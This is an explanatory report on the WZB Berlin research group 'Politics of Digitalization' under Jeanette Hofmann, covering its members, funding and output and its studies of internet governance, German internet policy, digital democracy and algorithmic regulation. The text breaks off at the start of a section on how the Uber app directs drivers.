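# The WZB research group "Politics of Digitalization": its agenda and output

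## The group, its members and its place in German research

"Politics of Digitalization" is a research group at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center (Wissenschaftszentrum Berlin für Sozialforschung), a non-university research institute. The political scientist Jeanette Hofmann has led it since 2013. Its members study how digital technology and political order shape each other. They have examined who makes the rules for the internet, how internet policy emerged in Germany, how digital media and democratic practice change together, and how algorithms steer behaviour. More recent work deals with platforms, digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence.

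Members of the German parliament from the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats founded the WZB in 1969. About 200 researchers work there, mainly in sociology, political science, economics and law, according to the Leibniz Association, the federation of research institutes that the German federal government and the states fund jointly. The association's senate evaluates each member institute at least once every seven years. Most of the reliable figures on the group come from the latest evaluation, *Stellungnahme zum Wissenschaftszentrum Berlin für Sozialforschung, Berlin (WZB)* (2025).

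The WZB divides its work into seven research areas. Most are built around a long-term department, usually under a tenured director, and also have temporary groups. The digitalisation area has no department, only three temporary groups: Hofmann's, one on work and production, and one on mobility. WZB groups normally run for five years and can be extended, so thirteen years is a long time for a group to last.

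The group combines political science, sociology, communication and media studies, and law. These disciplines are linked by a premise from science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies make and live with technology. The premise is that social and technical norms jointly produce digital change, which rules out treating the internet as an outside force acting on politics. The resulting work varies quite a bit in approach. A 2019 article by former member Lena Ulbricht with Magnus Römer, on variety and uniformity among German data protection authorities, is fairly ordinary comparative politics. Her 2020 article with Florian Eyert and Florian Irgmaier, which treats the ride-hailing company Uber as a case of regulation by algorithm, is much closer to the sociology of technology.

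### One unit, two names

Hofmann joined the WZB's internet research in 1995, in the project group "Kulturraum Internet" ("cultural space internet"), and returned to the institute after posts elsewhere, including three years at the London School of Economics. In October 2013 she became head of the project group "The Internet Policy Field", which studied how internet regulation took institutional form at the national level. These dates come from Freie Universität Berlin's staff page, *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, but another entry on the page lists her as head of "Politics of Digitalization" since 2013 too.

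The two entries almost certainly describe a single unit that changed its name. The economics database IDEAS lists the group's working paper series, *Discussion Papers, Research Group Politics of Digitalization*, as the successor to that of the project group "The Internet Policy Field", and the series code still ends in "ipf". The Leibniz Association dates the present group from 2013, lists no separate predecessor, and mentions "The Internet Policy Field" only as the title of Hofmann's earlier research professorship.

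It is unclear exactly when the name changed, but two sources fit a date between late 2017 and 2020. re:publica's *Jeanette Hofmann*, a speaker profile on the Berlin digital conference's 2019 site, uses the old name and describes the Weizenbaum Institute, which dates from 2017, as "newly founded". The successor series of working papers has an entry for 2020. Ulbricht's CV lists a job she held from 2015 to 2017 under the new name, but people often relabel old posts with current names.

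The group's formal status in late 2026 is unclear. In the status report of March 2025, the WZB expected Hofmann to retire in May 2026 and the group to end with her departure. Profiles elsewhere still call her its head, including the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, which lists an appointment that began in January 2026, and Medientage München's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, an undated speaker profile for a media industry conference. Such pages lag behind events, so they are weak evidence that the group outlived its planned end.

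The closure would leave a gap, because the mobility group was due to end in 2025 and only the group on work and production was scheduled to continue, until 2030. The Leibniz senate evidently saw the problem and urged the WZB to keep research on digitalisation's effects on politics and society highly visible after the coming retirements.

### The members

Hofmann completed her doctoral thesis, on the unspoken theories behind German technology policy, at Freie Universität Berlin in 1992. Much of her later work reflects an interest in how policymakers picture a technology before they regulate it. The group around her has included people it employed itself and people from research groups she oversaw at the Weizenbaum Institute, the Berlin-Brandenburg institute for research on the networked society, with some overlap between the two.

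The earliest members came from the project group. Maximilian Hösl and Ronja Kniep traced how internet policy took shape in the German ministries. Benjamin Bergemann worked on data protection; in 2016 he and Hofmann published an article that called informed consent, the legal basis on which most websites process personal data, a phantom. Julia Pohle works on digital sovereignty and internet policy. The WZB made one of its postdocs co-head of the group in May 2024, and *Dr. Julia Pohle*, a profile at the Bavarian digital research institute bidt, identifies her as that co-head. Pohle has since become deputy director of the Centre Marc Bloch, a Franco-German research centre in Berlin, and now leads a project at the WZB. Her move from co-head to project lead is consistent with the planned closure but does not prove it.

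Robert Gorwa has a doctorate in political science and international relations from Oxford. He describes his subject as the politics of technology policymaking, especially in the platform economy. As a postdoctoral fellow at the WZB in 2024, he ran a regular seminar on digital policy there. He also co-founded the Platform Governance Research Network.

Lena Ulbricht was one of the people who moved between the two circles. According to her CV, she joined Hofmann's project group as a postdoc in 2015 and became deputy leader of "Assessing Big Data", which the federal research ministry funded. From 2017 to 2022 she led the Weizenbaum group "Quantification and Social Regulation", which her CV places at both institutes. In September 2022 she and the legal scholar Clara Iglesias Keller took over its successor, "Technology, Power, and Domination". Ulbricht left a year later for an interim professorship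 in Munich, and since October 2024 she has held a tenured chair for politics and digitalisation at the University of Hildesheim. Irgmaier wrote with her from 2016 onward, first about "big nudging", the use of large data sets to steer people's choices without forbidding anything, and then about algorithmic regulation.

The political theorist Thorsten Thiel belonged to the other early Weizenbaum group, "Democracy and Digitalisation". It and the quantification group ran until mid-September 2022, when "Technology, Power, and Domination" began. An organisation chart from November 2025 (Weizenbaum Institute, 2025) shows Hofmann and Iglesias Keller in charge of "Technology, Power, and Domination" and marks it as the WZB's contribution. Some pages name Hofmann as head of these groups and others name Ulbricht or Iglesias Keller, mostly because there were two roles. Hofmann was principal investigator,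 the senior researcher responsible for a group, while the others led the research from day to day.

### Three institutes and a university

The WZB helped found both of the other institutes. The WZB, Humboldt-Universität and the Berlin University of the Arts founded the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), with the Hans Bredow Institute in Hamburg as a partner, according to HIIG's research agenda (HIIG 2014). Hofmann has been one of its directors since April 2012. The Weizenbaum Institute began five years later as a consortium of seven institutions. The WZB coordinated the consortium and was responsible for its office (Weizenbaum Institute, *Annual Report 2017/18*). A separate association took over the coordination in September 2020 (Weizenbaum Institute, *Jahresbericht 2020/2021*). The Leibniz Association credits Hofmann's group with a central role in establishing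 the Weizenbaum Institute.

Hofmann has been professor of internet politics at Freie Universität Berlin since January 2017, on a fixed-term joint appointment with the WZB. Her seminars have stayed close to the group's research. One in summer 2022 dealt with what digital policy is and whether one can study it.

A biography of Hofmann on IPEX, the exchange platform of the European Union's parliaments, refers to her "network of research groups", which is probably the most accurate description of the arrangement. This arrangement makes it nearly impossible to credit a publication to one institute. For example, the article in which Berg, Rakowski and Thiel propose the concept of the "digital constellation" for studying how democracy changes form lists the research group "Democracy and Digitalisation", the Weizenbaum Institute and the WZB in a single affiliation line, with a postal address in Hardenbergstraße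 that is not the WZB's own. Hofmann's author profile at the journal Internet Policy Review lists all four institutions. Each of them can fairly count the same text as its own. A strict list of works by the WZB group alone would therefore be arbitrary, and it makes more sense to track publications by person.

The group's funding is also hard to separate from the Weizenbaum Institute's. From 2021 to 2023 the group received €1.3 million a year in project grants, about 13 per cent of what the whole WZB raised. Nearly all of it came from the federal research ministry, which also finances the Weizenbaum Institute. Much of the sum was therefore presumably Weizenbaum money, but the Leibniz Association gives no breakdown that would settle this. According to Ulbricht, she and Hofmann held €800,000 of the €50 million Weizenbaum grant for the phase from 2017, and €900,000 of another €50 million for the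 phase from 2022. These amounts cover several years and probably exclude Thiel's group, so they explain only part of the total. Whatever the Weizenbaum share, the group's reliance on one ministry's grants leaves it vulnerable if the ministry withdraws its support.

### How much weight the group carries

Hofmann's group is small, with 12.4 full-time positions by the Leibniz Association's count: 5.2 for researchers, 3.5 for doctoral candidates and 3.7 for service staff. In 2021–2023 it published an average of 25 articles a year, nine of them in peer-reviewed journals, and produced one monograph and one completed doctorate over the whole period. The group does not stand out on these measures. The neighbouring group on work and production, with 14 positions and the same grant income, published 33 articles a year, 16 of them peer-reviewed, and had five completed doctorates.

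The group does stand out for its advisory work. Its members wrote 13 of the 76 expert reviews the WZB reported for those years, more than all but two other units. Its output leans toward public and political use, so a count of journal articles will understate its work.

The best evidence of the group's standing in German political science is *Politik in der digitalen Gesellschaft* ("Politics in the Digital Society", 2019), which sets out the main problems and research perspectives of the subject. Hofmann edited it with Norbert Kersting, Claudia Ritzi and Wolf J. Schünemann, who came from other universities, and it was the first volume in a series of the same name. The editors' introduction, *Politikwissenschaft und die digitale Gesellschaft* (2019), surveys the state of digital research in the discipline and draws on the group's studies of internet policy as a policy field. Ulbricht contributed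 a chapter on big data and governance. A year earlier, she was lead author of a long chapter, written with Hofmann and seven others, that set out the dimensions of big data for political scientists. Hofmann's role as editor shows that colleagues elsewhere accepted her as one of the people who define the subject, though it doesn't prove that the group's own theses persuaded anyone.

Several of the group's main texts appeared in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, including Christian Katzenbach and Ulbricht's "Algorithmic governance" (2019) and Sebastian Berg and Hofmann's "Digital democracy" (2021). The journal reviews its articles, but it is also something of a house journal, because its managing editor is on the staff list of HIIG, where Hofmann is a research director, and Hofmann sits on the journal's managing board. Publication there is weaker evidence of outside recognition than the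 special issue on algorithmic regulation that Ulbricht edited with the legal scholar Karen Yeung for *Regulation & Governance* in 2022.

Hofmann's advisory posts are the most visible part of the record. They begin in earnest with the Bundestag's inquiry commission on the internet and digital society, of which she was an expert member from 2010 to 2013. For its final report the German Bundestag (2013) collected closing essays by the experts, and hers bore the title "Die Enquete war ein Netzknoten" ("The inquiry was a network node"). The Weizenbaum Institute lists many later appointments:

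- spokesperson of the working group on digitalisation and democracy at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences (2017–2020)
- chair of the independent commission for the federal government's Third Engagement Report, on civic engagement (2018–2019)
- member of the European Commission's expert group on the platform economy (2018–2020)
- co-chair of the executive committee of NETmundial+10, a follow-up to the 2014 NETmundial conference in Brazil on the future of internet governance
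- member of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences (since October 2025)
- member of the media council of the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (January 2026 to December 2031)

The list of appointments is good evidence that ministries, parliaments and academies want to hear from her, but it doesn't show whether they follow her recommendations. She also holds the posts personally, and an institute cannot pass them on to a successor. This makes the question of what follows her retirement more pressing than it appears from the staff numbers.

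Hofmann's group is hard to compare with other German centres. The bidt in Munich and the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum are whole institutes for research on digitalisation, while her group is a dozen positions inside a general institute for social research. Alongside commentary, bidt's *Topic* page on digital policy features the institute's own survey finding that 66 per cent of people in Germany support a social media ban for children under 14. The survey provides quick evidence for a current dispute, whereas the Berlin group's best-known works are concepts and case studies that stay relevant for longer.

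Six of the specialised institutes have also begun to act together, as a network. It received the federal research minister, Dorothee Bär, in January 2026, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Federal Minister Bär visits Network for Digitalisation Research in Berlin* (2026). The speakers included the scientific directors of the Weizenbaum Institute and of the Hamburg media institute. A single research group is not represented in its own right in such a network, so the Berlin group's influence there depends on the institutes it helped to build.

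## From network ethnography to internet policy, 1994–2017

### The internet from the inside

The WZB's internet research goes back to "Kulturraum Internet", a project group that people from the institute and the Technical University of Berlin formed in 1994. The Volkswagen Foundation funded its main project from 1996 to 1998. Sabine Helmers, Ute Hoffmann and Jeanette Hofmann wanted to describe the net roughly as an ethnographer describes a village, by taking part in its life. They ran their own server and a mailing list, "Netzforum". Böhle (1999) remembered the list as an important German forum for internet matters in a review of the results, *Interaktionsraum Internet ... The Final Report*.

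The researchers studied Unix, the Internet Protocol and Usenet. Most internet servers ran on the Unix operating system, whose programmers were in the habit of sharing code, keeping systems open and letting data flow freely. These habits later shaped the "netiquette" of ordinary users. The Internet Protocol is the set of rules by which computers address and forward packets of data. To see how these rules change, the researchers followed debates about reforming them in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the engineers' standards body. One IETF veteran summed up how it makes decisions as "We reject presidents, kings and voting, we believe in rough consensus and running code". Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, carried about 200,000 articles a day by the summer of 1998. The researchers concentrated on the groups in which users argued about Usenet itself.

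Helmers, Hoffmann and Hofmann (1998), in *Internet... the final frontier*, concluded that change on the net is neither arbitrary nor anarchic. Nobody is in charge, but people coordinate from many points at once through technical and organisational arrangements, and individual preferences can become a standard for everyone. Part of the evidence was that the net had not collapsed as it grew, although observers kept predicting it would. But growth had drawbacks. Usenet broke up into districts with different forms of control. Administrators switched off Unix functions that had let outsiders use their machines, and put up firewalls. Internet service providers took over the management of addresses, once a public good, so power was concentrating among firms even while the data still travelled by distributed routes.

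Böhle admired the report but noted that it did not cover who employed the engineers or how far they depended on their employers. This gap is serious because, if a few companies paid the people who reached the "rough consensus", coordination was less distributed than it looked from inside a mailing list. Online participant observation is not a good way to find out who paid them.

In a later essay, *Monkeys, typewriters and networks*, Hoffmann and Hofmann (2002) read the conflict over packet switching as a dispute about whether operators or users govern the flow of information. A telephone network reserves capacity for each call, and its operator decides what the network can do. Packet switching cuts messages into pieces that share the lines with everyone else's. Donald Davies in Britain and Paul Baran in the United States worked it out independently in the 1960s. Davies wanted cheap data transmission,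 and Baran wanted a network that could survive an attack. Engineers at the American telephone company AT&T thought the idea preposterous. In 1976 the telephone companies settled on their own standard, X.25, which would have kept control with a single operator in each country. Hoffmann and Hofmann also thought that luck had a lot to do with the outcome.

### Two arguments about internet governance

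From about 2000 Hofmann turned to internet governance, the coordination and rule-making by which states and others keep the internet running. An early subject was the domain name system and the organisation that manages it, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The new field's subject was hard to define, and the title of a 2005 article by Hofmann translates as "a regulative idea in search of its object". The field did have a model, multi-stakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society make rules together.

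Hofmann (2016), in *Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance*, called the multi-stakeholder model a fiction because it makes the messy and ambiguous reality of internet governance look coherent, as a good story does. She did not deny that multi-stakeholder processes exist. People who believe the story derive expectations and benchmarks from it and struggle to live up to them. In this sense the concept is performative, because it changes the practice it is supposed to describe. Some of the goals could never be fully reached, which Hofmann, borrowing from the political theorist Yaron Ezrahi, calls a publicly "believable impossibility". She singles out three ideas that give the fiction its force: that multi-stakeholder bodies can represent the whole world, that they democratise politics beyond the nation state, and that they produce better results.

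The Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting that cannot make binding decisions, is one of Hofmann's two examples, along with ICANN. Nobody elects the people who attend, so the forum cannot literally represent the world's internet users. But once its organisers describe it as open to everyone affected, they have to answer for absent regions and underfunded civil society groups, which the organisers of an ordinary expert meeting would not. In a separate paper, *Dismantling and Assembling a Governance Regime*, Hofmann described the forum as an integral but somewhat fragile part of the internet's regulatory landscape, which is consistent with its depending largely on other people's belief in it.

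One objection is that a fiction can also serve as cover. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* points out that people apply the label to processes with little real inclusion, some of which may be a front for corporate self-regulation or for decisions a government has already taken. It proposes four criteria for distinguishing these from processes with meaningful inclusion. Hofmann could reply that the fiction itself generates such benchmarks. This is probably true, but her argument explains why people keep trying without offering a way to measure whether they succeed, so it doesn't help an organisation decide whether a given process is worth joining.

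The other argument concerns the word "governance". In *Between coordination and regulation* (2017), Hofmann, Christian Katzenbach and Kirsten Gollatz started from a contradiction in the literature. Many scholars use the word for deliberate steering, yet they also describe the internet as an order that emerges from scattered activities which nobody steers. On the narrow reading, governance misses much of what shaped the internet. On the wide one, practically everything counts as governance. The three authors kept the terms apart as follows:

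- Coordination is the everyday adjustment of people's actions to one another.
- Governance is reflexive coordination. It begins at "critical moments", when a routine stops working and the people involved have to coordinate how they coordinate.
- Regulation is a targeted intervention, public or private, that aims to influence the behaviour of others.

The older ethnography illustrates the definition. Network operators who forward one another's packets are coordinating. When the IETF's engineers argued about how to replace the protocol's existing rules, that was governance. A law that forbids operators to slow down a competitor's traffic is regulation. The definition is also consistent with the 1998 finding, since anyone applying it looks for order first in what participants do and only then in what authorities want.

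The scheme is weakest on power that nobody contests. A company can shape behaviour without any critical moment by setting a default that nobody questions. If it did so on purpose, this can count as regulation under the scheme. If the effect was a by-product of an engineering decision, it counts as ordinary coordination, and the more smoothly it works, the less a researcher looking for disruptions will notice it. Julia Pohle's *Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites* (2016) nevertheless uses both arguments to follow how ideas take shape in a multi-stakeholder process, the dispute over "enhanced cooperation" in internet governance.

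### When does a subject become a policy field?

With the project group "The Internet Policy Field", Hofmann's research moved from global bodies to German politics. The group asked why, after two decades of argument in Germany about the internet, it still had no settled place among areas such as environmental or economic policy. In *Entstehung von Politikfeldern*, Haunss and Hofmann (2015) started from a standard definition of a policy field as a lasting constellation of problems, actors, institutions and measures, and showed that it leaves out public argument. A school has all four elements (knowledge to pass on, teachers and pupils, a building, and lessons), but it becomes a matter of education policy only when people argue in public about its aims and funding.

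So a field needs politicisation, by which Haunss and Hofmann mean two things that usually go together. A matter moves into public debate or into political institutions, and people come to see that it could be otherwise. A field also needs individuation, the successful claim that the matter is distinct and that existing policy areas can't handle it. Each process has an opponent. Depoliticisation takes a matter out of dispute, and subsumption treats it as a special case of something familiar. Crossing the two pairs gives four outcomes:

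| | Subsumption | Individuation |
|---|---|---|
| Depoliticisation | Administrative-technocratic usurpation: existing authorities absorb the matter (broadband expansion) | Differentiation: special rules or bodies develop with little public dispute (net neutrality) |
| Politicisation | Political usurpation: people fight over the matter, but in the terms of an older field (copyright, ACTA) | A new policy field (the inquiry commission and the Digital Agenda) |

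Administrations normally work by depoliticisation and subsumption, which is why Haunss and Hofmann regard a new field as an anomaly.

Broadband expansion is a typical case. Internet service providers founded a German data exchange point in 1995 to cut their costs, and fast connections became affordable for most households only after 2004. Government agencies treated these developments as a matter of competition and infrastructure, and hardly anyone outside a specialist community noticed. This began to change in 2009, when the federal government announced a broadband strategy and ministers, companies and associations started to argue about rural coverage and slow fibre construction.

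Net neutrality is the principle that network operators treat all data alike, regardless of sender or content. It gave regulators an idea specific to the internet, and a 2012 reform of the telecommunications act made it possible to protect the principle by law. The debate stayed mostly among experts, who framed it in technical and economic terms. In 2013 Deutsche Telekom announced data caps that would exempt its own multimedia services. A petition against this gathered 50,000 signatures within days, but no public comparable to the American one formed. The case does not fit neatly into its category, because the reform extended an existing law to promote competition. Haunss and Hofmann themselves call the process a hybrid of individuation and subsumption.

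In the copyright dispute, rights holders wanted the rules for physical goods extended to digital ones, while their opponents wanted to keep the right to make private copies, which also came from the world of physical goods. Hardly anyone in politics supported the one proposal that broke with the old framework, a "culture flat rate" that all internet users would pay in return for free copying. In the similar conflict over the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), supporters presented the treaty as cooperation between customs authorities and negotiated it in secret. Opponents attacked the secrecy and the threat to civil rights, and the European Parliament rejected the treaty in July 2012. Neither camp mainly argued that the internet was a separate matter that needed its own rules.

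The case for treating internet policy as a new field begins with a law that the family minister, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed in 2009. The federal police would draw up secret lists of websites with images of child abuse, and providers would have to block them. Opponents feared an infrastructure for censorship and demanded that the authorities delete the material instead. More than 130,000 people signed a petition against the law. The Bundestag passed it anyway, but the government suspended it before it took effect, and parliament repealed it in 2011. Members of all parties concluded that they knew too little about the internet, and in 2010 they set up the inquiry commission on which Hofmann sat. A permanent Bundestag committee followed, and in 2014 the government adopted a "Digital Agenda" under three ministries. Internet policy was now both publicly disputed and claimed as a subject in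 its own right.

Even this evidence is modest. The committee met behind closed doors and could only advise. Hofmann was also writing about a commission she had belonged to, as the article discloses in a note. The German material has only about one case per cell, with several shifting towards another cell, so it illustrates the scheme without testing it. Haunss and Hofmann take a similar view, calling the four outcomes ideal types and leaving open whether internet policy might turn out to be a short episode.

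### Organisation charts as evidence

The group then looked for traces of the policy field inside the ministries. In *Analysing internet policy as a field of struggle*, Pohle, Hösl and Kniep (2016) used the concept of inscription from science and technology studies. They argued that just as engineers build their views of the world into technical objects, officials build theirs into units, job titles and strategy papers, which then steer the people who work with them. Hösl and Kniep (2020) expanded this into a full study in *Auf den Spuren eines Politikfeldes*. They traced changes in the organisation charts of the economics and interior ministries from 1995 to 2016, and used eight interviews with senior officials, each lasting at least two hours, to find out the reasons for those changes.

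The economics ministry had a working group from 1995 on the "information society", the fashionable term for an economy that runs on information technology. Some officials thought ordinary competition policy was enough. Others, in the industry division, wanted a dedicated strategy, and the minister, Günter Rexrodt, saw merit in both positions. The group took the lead on the government's strategy paper "Info 2000", a reference point for the Multimedia Act of 1997, Germany's first internet law. It started outside the ministry's regular hierarchy, joined it in 1996 and had become a subdivision by 1999. Critics such as the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club had no seat on the expert bodies that contributed ideas to this process.

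The interior ministry's involvement with the internet began with fears that computers would fail when the year changed from 99 to 00. A crisis team spent New Year's Eve in the building. Little went wrong, but in 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread around the world by e-mail, and the ministry was having trouble with a new version of its police database. In March 2002 it pooled its expertise in an "IT Staff" that reported to the ministry's leadership. One official told Hösl and Kniep that taking responsibilities away from existing divisions amounts to a declaration of war on the apparatus.

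The founders of the IT Staff left the information technology of the police and the domestic intelligence service with the division for public security. As a result, one division was responsible for protecting computer systems, while another wanted the security agencies to be able to break into them. The two argued about encryption for more than ten years and took their disagreements to successive ministers. Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013 strengthened both sides, since they showed how exposed German networks were and what a well-equipped service could do. In 2014 the ministry gave each division a new cyber unit and put both units under the same person, a rare arrangement in a German ministry. The economics ministry drew a different lesson from the disclosures, that Germany depended on foreign technology. It made a new unit responsible for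 "digital sovereignty", among other things.

Hösl and Kniep also tracked which terms appeared in the ministries' organisation charts. Activists used "Netzpolitik" (net politics) to mean the defence of a free and open internet. The interior ministry set up a project group under that name in 2010 and dissolved it a year later. Officials in the economics ministry preferred "Digitalpolitik", which they thought neutral or broader. Hösl and Kniep consider this choice political in itself. They define a policy field by the good it protects, as environmental policy protects air and water. They found that the economics ministry protected the internet mainly for the sake of growth, and the interior ministry mainly for the sake of state security. They conclude that German internet policy is a field with weak autonomy.

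The organisation charts are strong evidence for when units appeared. The explanations are less reliable because they come from career officials who helped build those units and had some reason to present them as important. The 2020 study is not an independent check on the earlier essay, since both seem to rest on the same eight interviews. The 2020 study also leaves out activists and companies, as Hösl and Kniep acknowledge.

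The ministries set up their first specialised units in 1995 and 2002, long before the protests of 2009. In Haunss and Hofmann's 2015 theory, such units without much public dispute are a case of differentiation, and a field emerges only with politicisation. Hösl and Kniep, however, count the same units as the beginnings of the field. Their ministry studies therefore do not really test the 2015 theory, because they use a different definition of a field, one that allows officials to start it among themselves.

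### The digital ministry of 2025

Haunss and Hofmann ended their article by asking whether the next parliamentary term would bring an internet ministry, or whether the economics, interior or transport ministry would take over internet policy. Neither happened for a decade. In 2018 the government appointed Dorothee Bär as minister of state for digital affairs in the chancellery, and in 2021 the transport ministry put "digital" at the front of its name. In May 2025, after the third federal election since the article, Friedrich Merz's government created a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung) under the former retail executive Karsten Wildberger.

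This looks like a clear answer to the question of individuation. Internet policy has lasted, and a government has accepted that it needs its own ministry. The scheme also helps explain why that ministry does not cover the whole field. Copyright stayed with the justice ministry after decades of subsumption there, and the interior ministry kept the Federal Office for Information Security.

Politicisation is harder to establish. No protest like that of 2009 preceded the new ministry, and its name ties digital policy to administrative reform, which few people oppose. One could therefore classify digital policy as a new field or as a case of differentiation, and the scheme can't settle which, because it doesn't specify how much dispute a field needs or for how long. Hösl and Kniep's test, which asks what good is being protected, is more useful here. The ministry's name suggests an efficient state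 rather than the activists' free and open internet, so digital policy has gained organisational independence faster than a distinct purpose.

The scheme also cannot explain the timing. Politicisation and individuation may be necessary for a new field, but in Germany coalition talks decide who gets which ministry. Hösl and Kniep had already found this for 1998, when responsibility for the information society passed to the economics ministry mainly because of bargaining between the Social Democrats and the Greens. The scheme also covers only national politics. An EU regulation set binding rules on net neutrality in 2015, so the issue was no longer confined to German competition law, and no German ministry had to claim responsibility for it.

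Hösl and Kniep compared internet policy with environmental policy, which also began inside the interior ministry, in 1969. Environmental policy got its own ministry in 1986, which has survived every change of government since, while the digital ministry has not yet been through one.

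## Digital democracy and regulation by algorithm, 2017–2022

Until 2017 the Berlin researchers had mostly asked who makes the rules for the internet. The founding of the Weizenbaum Institute that year gave Hofmann's circle the means to take on two broader subjects, while Hösl and Kniep were still studying the ministries. Thiel's research group, "Democracy and Digitalization", studied how digital media change self-government, and Ulbricht's, "Quantification and Social Regulation", studied what happens when software applies the rules. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Democracy and Digitalization*, Thiel's group worked on political participation, the public sphere, and law and domination, and combined democratic theory with empirical research in every project.

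Hofmann also addressed the first of these subjects in her advisory work, notably in the Third Engagement Report, which dealt with young people's civic engagement in the digital age.

### Does technology strengthen or harm democracy?

Gilardi, in *Digital Technology Politics Policy Making*, describes how opinion swung between hope and fear, as social media was seen first as a weapon against autocrats and later as a tool for attacking democracies. Berg and Hofmann (2021), in *Digital democracy*, reject both views because each treats technology as the cause and democracy as what it affects. They define digital democracy as the relationship between collective self-government and the digital infrastructures through which people practise it.

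They begin with three earlier waves of enthusiasm. In the 1980s, enthusiasts expected cable television with a return channel to revive the Athenian assembly as an electronic town hall. In the 1990s, internet pioneers such as John Perry Barlow expected free individuals to govern themselves in cyberspace, beyond the reach of any state. In the 2000s, blogs and other services that let users publish were supposed to bring mass participation to representative democracy. The hope for a more direct democracy returned with each new technology, which suggests that the hope came from people rather than from the technology.

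Berg and Hofmann argue that democracy is always changing, with or without new technology, because its principles, such as freedom, equality and popular sovereignty, conflict with one another and people keep reinterpreting them. They also argue that self-government always needs a medium. Citizens shape society through laws and representatives, and form their opinions through newspapers, broadcasters and parties. On this view, the internet could not restore an unmediated democracy because there never was one.

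The third premise is that technology is a "space of possibilities", a term Berg and Hofmann take from the philosophy of technology. Its features make some uses easier than others but don't determine which ones people choose. If all this is right, nobody can infer a technology's political effect from its design alone, because the effect also depends on the social, cultural and economic changes around it.

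In the public sphere, for example, almost anyone can now publish, and the traditional mass media have lost some of their power to set the agenda. Trust in institutions and elites was also falling, and people increasingly expected public debate to serve as a check on those in power. Berg and Hofmann attribute the result to the combination of social media and these changing attitudes, rather than to either alone.

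Berg and Hofmann describe the effect of digital media on politics as "re-intermediation", in which some intermediaries weaken while others, such as platforms, campaign organisations and civic software projects, take over part of their work. Many other writers call the effect "disintermediation", meaning that digital media cut out political intermediaries.

### Political parties as an example

Parties have been losing members, and many people now prefer short campaigns on single issues to years of meetings. Berg and Hofmann argue that parties are still needed, even though activists can mobilise thousands of people with a hashtag, because most digital movements are fragile. A movement that depends on public attention can easily neglect its ties to the parliaments and parties where politicians make decisions.

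Instead, they see parties changing form. "Platform parties" move their members' debates and votes online, hoping to make them more direct and transparent. The best-known example is probably Italy's Five Star Movement with its participation platform, Rousseau. Other parties have opened up to temporary supporters who never join. Outside the parties, activists have built participation software such as Decidim, and Barcelona has used digital participation to involve residents in running the city.

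The same possibilities also serve less democratic ends. Campaign managers use personal data to tailor messages to small groups of voters, which gives party headquarters more control. Primaries and online mobilisation weaken party elites, but they also help celebrities and demagogues. In each case someone still mediates between citizens and decisions, so it matters who runs the platform and for what purpose.

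*Empowering digital democracy* reports that advocates of these experiments expect them to build trust, engage citizens and improve decisions. Advocates can cite large online deliberations on national issues in France and Brazil. In Berg and Hofmann's view, such cases prove that the technology can be used democratically, but not that it tends towards democratic use.

The argument's weakness is that it is very hard to refute, because Berg and Hofmann do not say what evidence would count against it. If a participation platform flourishes in one city and fails in another, both results fit the claim that outcomes are contingent. The claim could be made testable, though. If platforms with the same design had the same effects in countries with very different parties, laws and media, technology would have more influence than Berg and Hofmann allow. It would count against re-intermediation if a party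 let its members decide online for years and no new group of moderators, administrators or leaders gained power over the agenda. The article reviews other people's research and makes no such comparison.

Berg and Hofmann also say that the links between the public sphere, democratic practice and digital media are hard to understand in terms of cause and effect. This is unhelpful for legislators, because a parliament considering whether to restrict targeted political advertising needs some estimate of its effects, even one that holds for only one country and a few years. The argument is more useful as a warning against assuming that a result from one country will hold in another.

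### Steering by algorithm

Berg and Hofmann also discuss power, noting that governments demand data from platforms for police work and make them enforce the law, for example by removing illegal content. Ulbricht's group studied this kind of power more closely by examining how a piece of software gets people to behave in a certain way.

The group started from the work of the legal scholar Karen Yeung. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Yeung (2018) used the term for decision-making systems that continually collect data to manage a risk or change behaviour, with a goal that someone has specified in advance. She divided the process into standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification, three parts that come from cybernetics, the study of control systems. In a thermostat, these correspond to the target temperature, the thermometer and the switch for the heating.

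Yeung's scheme divides algorithmic regulation into eight types, based on two options for each of three parts. The standard may be fixed or adaptive, the information may be historic data or predictions, and the system may carry out the consequence automatically or recommend it to a person. A speed camera that triggers fines automatically, for instance, combines a fixed standard, historic data and automatic execution. A program that predicts where burglaries will happen and advises the police where to patrol differs from the camera in at least two ways, since it uses predictions and only recommends an action.

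In *Algorithmic social ordering* (2018), Florian Eyert, Florian Irgmaier and Ulbricht sought a scheme that described more fully how such systems work. They first adopted the legal scholar Julia Black's definition of regulation as a sustained and focused attempt to alter other people's behaviour according to defined standards or purposes. Under this definition, both companies and states can regulate, and their rules need not be legitimate. The definition is close to the one Hofmann, Katzenbach and Gollatz had given a year earlier, and it likewise excludes unintended effects.

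In their full 2020 article, the three authors also renamed Yeung's components. The new names shift attention from the technical steps to the choices behind them.

| Yeung's component | New name | What a researcher looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Representation | Who decides which facts about people to record, and which to leave out |
| Standard setting | Direction | How a broad goal becomes something a computer can measure |
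| Behaviour modification | Intervention | By what means the system moves people towards the goal |

The last component needed the most work. Yeung had distinguished systems that act automatically from those that leave a person in charge, but this distinction explains little about why people's behaviour changes. Eyert and his co-authors borrowed an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, in which a hotel manager wants guests to leave their room keys at the desk. The manager can try to persuade guests that returning the key is the right thing to do, or he can attach a heavy weight to the key so that nobody wants to carry it around. They call the first method incorporation, because it changes the person, and the second excorporation, because it changes the person's surroundings.

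### How the Uber app directs drivers

Eyert and colleagues analysed the routine of an Uber ride using their three components. Uber presents itself as a neutral go-between for drivers and passengers. A driver signals in the app that he is available. The app offers him a nearby passenger, whom he can accept or decline, and suggests a route. After the ride, the passenger rates the driver out of five stars.

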